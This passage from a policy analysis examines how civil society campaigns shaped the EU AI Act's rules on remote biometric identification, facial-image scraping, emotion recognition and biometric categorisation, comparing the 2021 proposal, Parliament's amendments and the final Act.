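| Ban post RBI | Banned, except for police searches over a specific serious crime, with a court's prior authorisation | Allowed as high-risk, with extra rules for police |
| Cover all users | Real-time ban covers everyone | Real-time ban covers law enforcement only |
| Ban export | Export of prohibited systems banned | No export ban |
| Drop the "prior knowledge" clause | Clause kept | Clause dropped |
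| Ban untargeted scraping | Banned for biometric data from social media or CCTV | Banned for facial images from the internet or CCTV |
| Ban police use of private databases | No separate ban | No separate ban |

Parliament also adopted some of EDRi's language. Its version of recital 8 stated that the definition of remote biometric identification applies even where there are warning notices and "is not de facto annulled by pre-enrolment", almost exactly as EDRi had put it five months earlier. This is more direct evidence of the campaign's influence than anything the petition produced.

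The final Act defines remote biometric identification (RBI) as identifying people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance", by comparison with a reference database. This deals with the main flaw in the proposal's definition, because the test no longer depends on what the operator knows. A passenger who walks under a ceiling camera is not actively involved, unlike one who steps up to a kiosk.

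The ban on scraping, in Article 5(1)(e), is the campaign's clearest success on this part of the proposal. It prohibits companies as well as police from selling or using AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping. It does not cover other biometric data, such as voices, and it does not expressly forbid police to search a database that somebody else has built.

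The final Act left the law for private users mostly unchanged. Article 5, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, leaves biometric processing for purposes other than law enforcement to Article 9 of the GDPR.

### Article 26(10) and the length of a "significant delay"

Article 26(10) of the final Act regulates post RBI by police. To search for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime, police must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They may not search in an untargeted way with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a threat of a crime or a missing person. They also may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a match alone.

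This is more than the Commission proposed and less than Parliament wanted. It covers any criminal offence, not just serious ones. Police also need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. That exemption could remove much of the benefit, because police commonly use facial recognition to identify an unknown person. Officers trying to identify a man filmed throwing a stone in Hamburg could probably have relied on the exemption.

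Outsiders will find it hard to check how police use these powers. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) points out that police have to register high-risk systems only in a non-public section of the EU database, with limited information. Private companies do not have to register their use of such systems.

The Act still gives no figure for a "significant delay". The Commission's 2025 guidelines leave it to case-by-case assessment. As the law firm Freshfields summarises their rule of thumb, a delay is generally significant if the person has probably left the place by the time the system processes the data. This follows from the Commission's original concern, since police cannot stop someone who has gone. But as EDRi feared, police can film a demonstration, wait for the crowd to go home and then identify people from the recording without breaching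 the ban.

In Hungary, the timing of a search would therefore decide which rule applied. Attending a banned march is not among the serious crimes for which the final Act allows real-time RBI, so police could not lawfully use it to identify marchers during the march. Article 26(10) would govern a search the next day. Hungarian law treated attendance as a petty offence, not a crime, so a search for ordinary participants would arguably lack the required link to a criminal offence. But Article 26(10) is one of the postponed high-risk rules and will not apply until December 2027. Until then, data protection law is the main EU restriction on such searches, as it was when the campaign began.

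## Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Software can assess people on camera without identifying them. For example, it might classify a worker as looking angry. The 2021 proposal called this emotion recognition and did not ban it or biometric categorisation.

### The two definitions and Article 52

The proposal defined an emotion recognition system as one for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from people's biometric data, and a biometric categorisation system as one for assigning people to categories using the same kind of data. Its examples of categories ranged from hair colour and tattoos to ethnic origin and sexual or political orientation.

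Article 52 required that people be informed about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems, but exempted categorisation systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing and investigating crime.

The proposal was stricter about some official uses of emotion recognition. It classed tools as high-risk if police or migration authorities used them as lie detectors or to detect a person's emotional state. Makers of these tools would have had to meet standards for accuracy, data quality and human oversight, but could have certified their own compliance.

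The EU had already paid for such a tool, iBorderCtrl. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition* describes it as a system for questioning migrants, with pilots planned in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. In September 2023 the EU's Court of Justice refused to release documents about the project, citing commercial interests.

### Data that identify nobody

EDRi and Access Now (2021), a digital rights group in its network, found the same gap in both definitions. It arose in four steps.

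1. The rules covered a system only if it worked from "biometric data".
2. The proposal copied its definition of biometric data from the GDPR. The data had to describe a person's body or behaviour and also "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person.
3. Some bodily data do not single anyone out. Millions of people share a skin colour, and many share a heart rate.
4. A company whose software guessed ethnic origin from skin colour could therefore argue that the rules did not apply, so its customers need not inform anyone.

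The gap was probably narrower for cameras than for other sensors. The definition gave facial images as an example of biometric data, and a regulator could argue that a photograph allows identification even if the company never attempts it. A wristband that infers stress from pulse and sweat was more likely to fall outside the rules.

In August 2021 EDRi proposed a new legal category, "human features", covering biometric, physiological, behavioural and neurological signals. Access Now's joint paper of May 2022, *Prohibit remote biometric categorisation in publicly accessible spaces*, instead proposed "biometrics-based data". Its January 2023 update, *Prohibit biometric categorisation in publicly accessible spaces, and any discriminatory biometric categorisation*, defined this as data from the technical processing of bodily or behavioural signals, whether or not they identify anyone. This was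 neater because it closed the gap left by the GDPR's definition of biometric data without changing that definition.

Parliament's lead negotiators soon took up the idea in their draft report. Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft report* (2022) welcomed the new term and the changes to the definitions of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. But the draft added no bans on either practice.

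In support of such bans, the groups argued that the inferences are scientifically invalid, that they discriminate even when accurate, and that informing people does not prevent the harm.

### Whether the inferences work

Access Now relied on a 2019 review of the evidence that faces reveal emotions, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. They concluded that the science was "ill-equipped to support" technology companies' efforts to read emotions. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. People also scowl when concentrating. An employer whose software treats a scowl as anger would therefore miss most angry workers and flag some who were only concentrating.

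Other research suggests that expressions do carry information. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Alan Cowen and colleagues used software to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. They found that 16 facial expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world. But they compared expressions with situations, such as weddings, not with what each person felt, so their findings don't show that an employer can judge from a particular worker's expression whether that worker is happy.

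The evidence supports the claim that software cannot reliably tell what an individual feels from their face alone. EDRi went further, calling emotion recognition a flawed system that "no amount of improvements to accuracy or performance can ever fix", but no review of existing evidence can establish that. Access Now was more cautious and would have allowed exceptions if scientists later proved that some systems worked and respected fundamental rights.

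On biometric categorisation, both groups accepted that software can sort people by hair colour fairly accurately. They objected that the proposal listed hair colour alongside sexual and political orientation, as if software could detect all of them from a person's body.

Access Now thought the list must refer to the work of Michal Kosinski, a business school professor, and compared his work to phrenology, the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the skull. Kosinski and a co-author reported that software shown photographs of one gay and one heterosexual man correctly identified the gay man 81% of the time. The photographs came from a dating site, so critics suspected that the software was responding to grooming and camera angles.

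Even if the 81% figure held up elsewhere, the software would be unreliable in a crowd. Suppose it classified 81% of both gay and heterosexual men correctly, and scanned 10,000 men, of whom 500 were gay. It would label 405 gay men and 1,805 heterosexual men as gay, so more than four in five of its "gay" labels would be wrong.

Access Now also objected on principle that such inferences treat opinions as biologically fixed: "I can change my political views, but I cannot change my face." The objection confuses correlation with determination. Software could predict someone's politics slightly better than chance from their beard or glasses even though they can change their mind.

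### Harm from accurate systems

If software correctly reveals that someone is gay, it can expose them to a hostile family, employer or police force. Better accuracy would increase this danger, so the discrimination argument would still hold even if scientific progress refuted the first argument.

This argument applies less directly to emotion recognition, where the evidence of discrimination mostly concerns errors. Access Now cited a study by Lauren Rhue which found that emotion recognition systems assigned more negative emotions to Black people. The joint paper added that software may misread disabled people because of an unusual expression, voice or way of moving. An accurate system would avoid these errors but could still coerce people. Access Now gave the example of Canon, which installed cameras in its Chinese offices that let only smiling workers enter certain rooms, so workers had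 to look happy regardless of what the software could infer about their feelings.

The joint paper warned that hair colour, though seemingly harmless, could be a proxy for race. Police might search for people with dark hair and brown eyes without using the software to infer their ethnic origin. A ban on inferring sensitive traits would not cover this if an officer, rather than the software, inferred their ethnicity.

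The groups therefore also wanted to ban all biometric categorisation in publicly accessible spaces. This would have closed the loophole, but because shops count as publicly accessible, it would also have banned supermarket tills that estimate a customer's age before selling alcohol.

Sorting people by sensitive traits can also help prevent discrimination. Testing whether facial recognition works equally well on darker skin requires labelling the test images by skin type. The January 2023 wording prohibited categorising people by race in any setting, with no exemption for such tests.

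The groups accepted one exemption for emotion recognition. EDRi's *The EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, an index of the joint papers, summarises it as covering legitimate assistive technologies for disabled people. An app might, for example, tell a blind person that a friend is smiling.

This exemption fits poorly with the claim that emotion recognition does not work, since software that misreads employees would also misread the blind person's friends. It makes more sense if the main objection is to power, because a blind person chooses the app and can ignore it, whereas an employer can impose a system on staff and punish them for the result.

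The EU's data protection regulators also wanted to allow certain health and research uses. In 2021 Access Now accepted research into emotions but rejected the health exception, arguing that patients needed protection from "a pseudoscientific product". Yet regulators could protect patients by requiring evidence that each medical product works, without banning those that do.

### What a notice can do

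EDRi gave three examples of harms that a notice would not prevent: a system misgenders a trans person in public, an advertiser selects adverts by a person's predicted ethnicity, and an employer disciplines a worker for not showing the "right" emotions. The worker's case is the most persuasive, because few employees can avoid a camera at work and knowing about it may only make them act more cheerfully.

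A notice is more useful where people can leave or complain. A shopper who learns that an advertising screen is guessing their age can walk away or contact a regulator. EDRi recognised that people cannot challenge a system they do not know about, so it wanted to remove the crime exemption from Article 52 and have police inform suspects after an investigation.

The Commission's best defence of Article 52 was that data protection law still limited what companies could do with sensitive data. But EDRi pointed out that the GDPR already required organisations to inform people when processing their personal data, so the new duty might add little. The defence was even weaker for categorisation by police, because both data protection law and Article 52 placed fewer requirements on them.

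### Different demands from the same groups

The campaign asked for less than the organisations behind it did, especially on emotion recognition. EDRi and Access Now had been asking for a full ban on emotion recognition since August 2021, but both signed the campaign's milder letter of May 2022, which ARTICLE 19 published as *Open letter to MEPs* (2022).

| Document | Biometric categorisation | Emotion recognition |
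|---|---|---|
| Campaign statement, April 2021 | Criticises the proposal for allowing it | Not mentioned |
| EDRi analysis, August 2021 | Ban sorting by sensitive or legally protected traits | Ban |
| Access Now submission, August 2021 | Ban inferring traits that bodily data do not fully determine | Ban, with no health exception |
| Campaign letter, May 2022 | Stop "discriminatory or manipulative forms" | "Properly address" the risks |
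| Joint papers, May 2022 | Ban in public places, workplaces and education; ban inferring sensitive traits anywhere | Ban, except for assistive technology |

The most likely explanation for the milder wording is that Reclaim Your Face opposed mass surveillance in public spaces, whereas much emotion recognition takes place in offices, classrooms and interview rooms. But the wording meant that a politician could have met the campaign's demand with stricter rules instead of a ban.

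### Article 5(1)(f) and (g)

Parliament went further than the campaign's letter. Computer Weekly reported that Parliament's ban on emotion recognition covered policing, border management, workplaces and education. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* lists gender, race, ethnicity, citizenship, religion and political orientation among the sensitive characteristics covered by Parliament's ban on categorisation.

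The final Act includes part of each ban. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits selling or using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5(1)(g) prohibits categorising individuals based on their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.

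The final Act also largely closes the definitional gap. It does not use the term "biometrics-based data", but its definition of biometric data no longer requires that the data identify anyone, so the ban can cover a system that guesses race from skin colour. Some uncertainty remains because, under a recital, the definition should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's, which still contains that requirement.

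The Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which are not binding, explain how it reads the bans:

- A call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' emotions, but may use it on customers.
- The workplace ban protects job applicants as well as staff.
- The medical exception does not allow employers to monitor stress or burnout generally.
- Software that infers a worker's mood from the wording of an email is outside the ban, because text is not biometric data. Software that infers it from the way they type is covered.
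- A social network may not guess users' sexual orientation from their photographs in order to target adverts.

The worker disciplined for showing the "wrong" emotions is therefore protected, with one possible gap. Under the recitals, detecting a smile counts as emotion recognition only if the system uses it to infer an emotion. An employer with a door that opens only for smiling workers could claim that the system doesn't infer how they feel.

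The list of traits in Article 5(1)(g) is shorter than the joint paper's, which also included sex, gender identity, disability and migration status, so Article 5 still does not ban software that misgenders a trans person in public. The final Act treats emotion recognition, and categorisation by sensitive or protected traits, as high-risk where it does not ban them. This is stricter than the proposal, but the rules for these high-risk uses have been postponed until December 2027.

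### What police and border authorities may still do

The final Act dropped Parliament's ban on emotion recognition in policing and border control. Police may still use it on suspects, and migration authorities may use it on asylum seekers, if other EU and national law permits it. The Act's recitals express serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, and those concerns apply equally to police interviews and workplaces.

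The recitals justify the narrower ban by citing the imbalance of power at work and in education. But an asylum seeker questioned by a border officer has less power than most employees, as EDRi argued in 2021. The American privacy group EPIC (2024) told the Dutch data protection authority that emotion recognition should be illegal in all contexts.

Article 5(1)(g) also permits at least some categorisation by police. It exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, which allows the bias testing that the joint paper's wording might have prevented. It also exempts "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read broadly, this covers all categorisation by police. The recitals suggest a narrower meaning, limited to lawfully acquired data, and give sorting images by hair or eye colour as an example. On either reading, police may sort people by hair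 colour, which the joint paper warned would become a proxy for race.

The final Act has a weaker notice requirement than the proposal. Article 50, which replaced Article 52, extends the crime exemption for biometric categorisation to cover emotion recognition as well. Where the law permits police to use emotion recognition to investigate a crime, Article 50 does not require them to tell the suspect.
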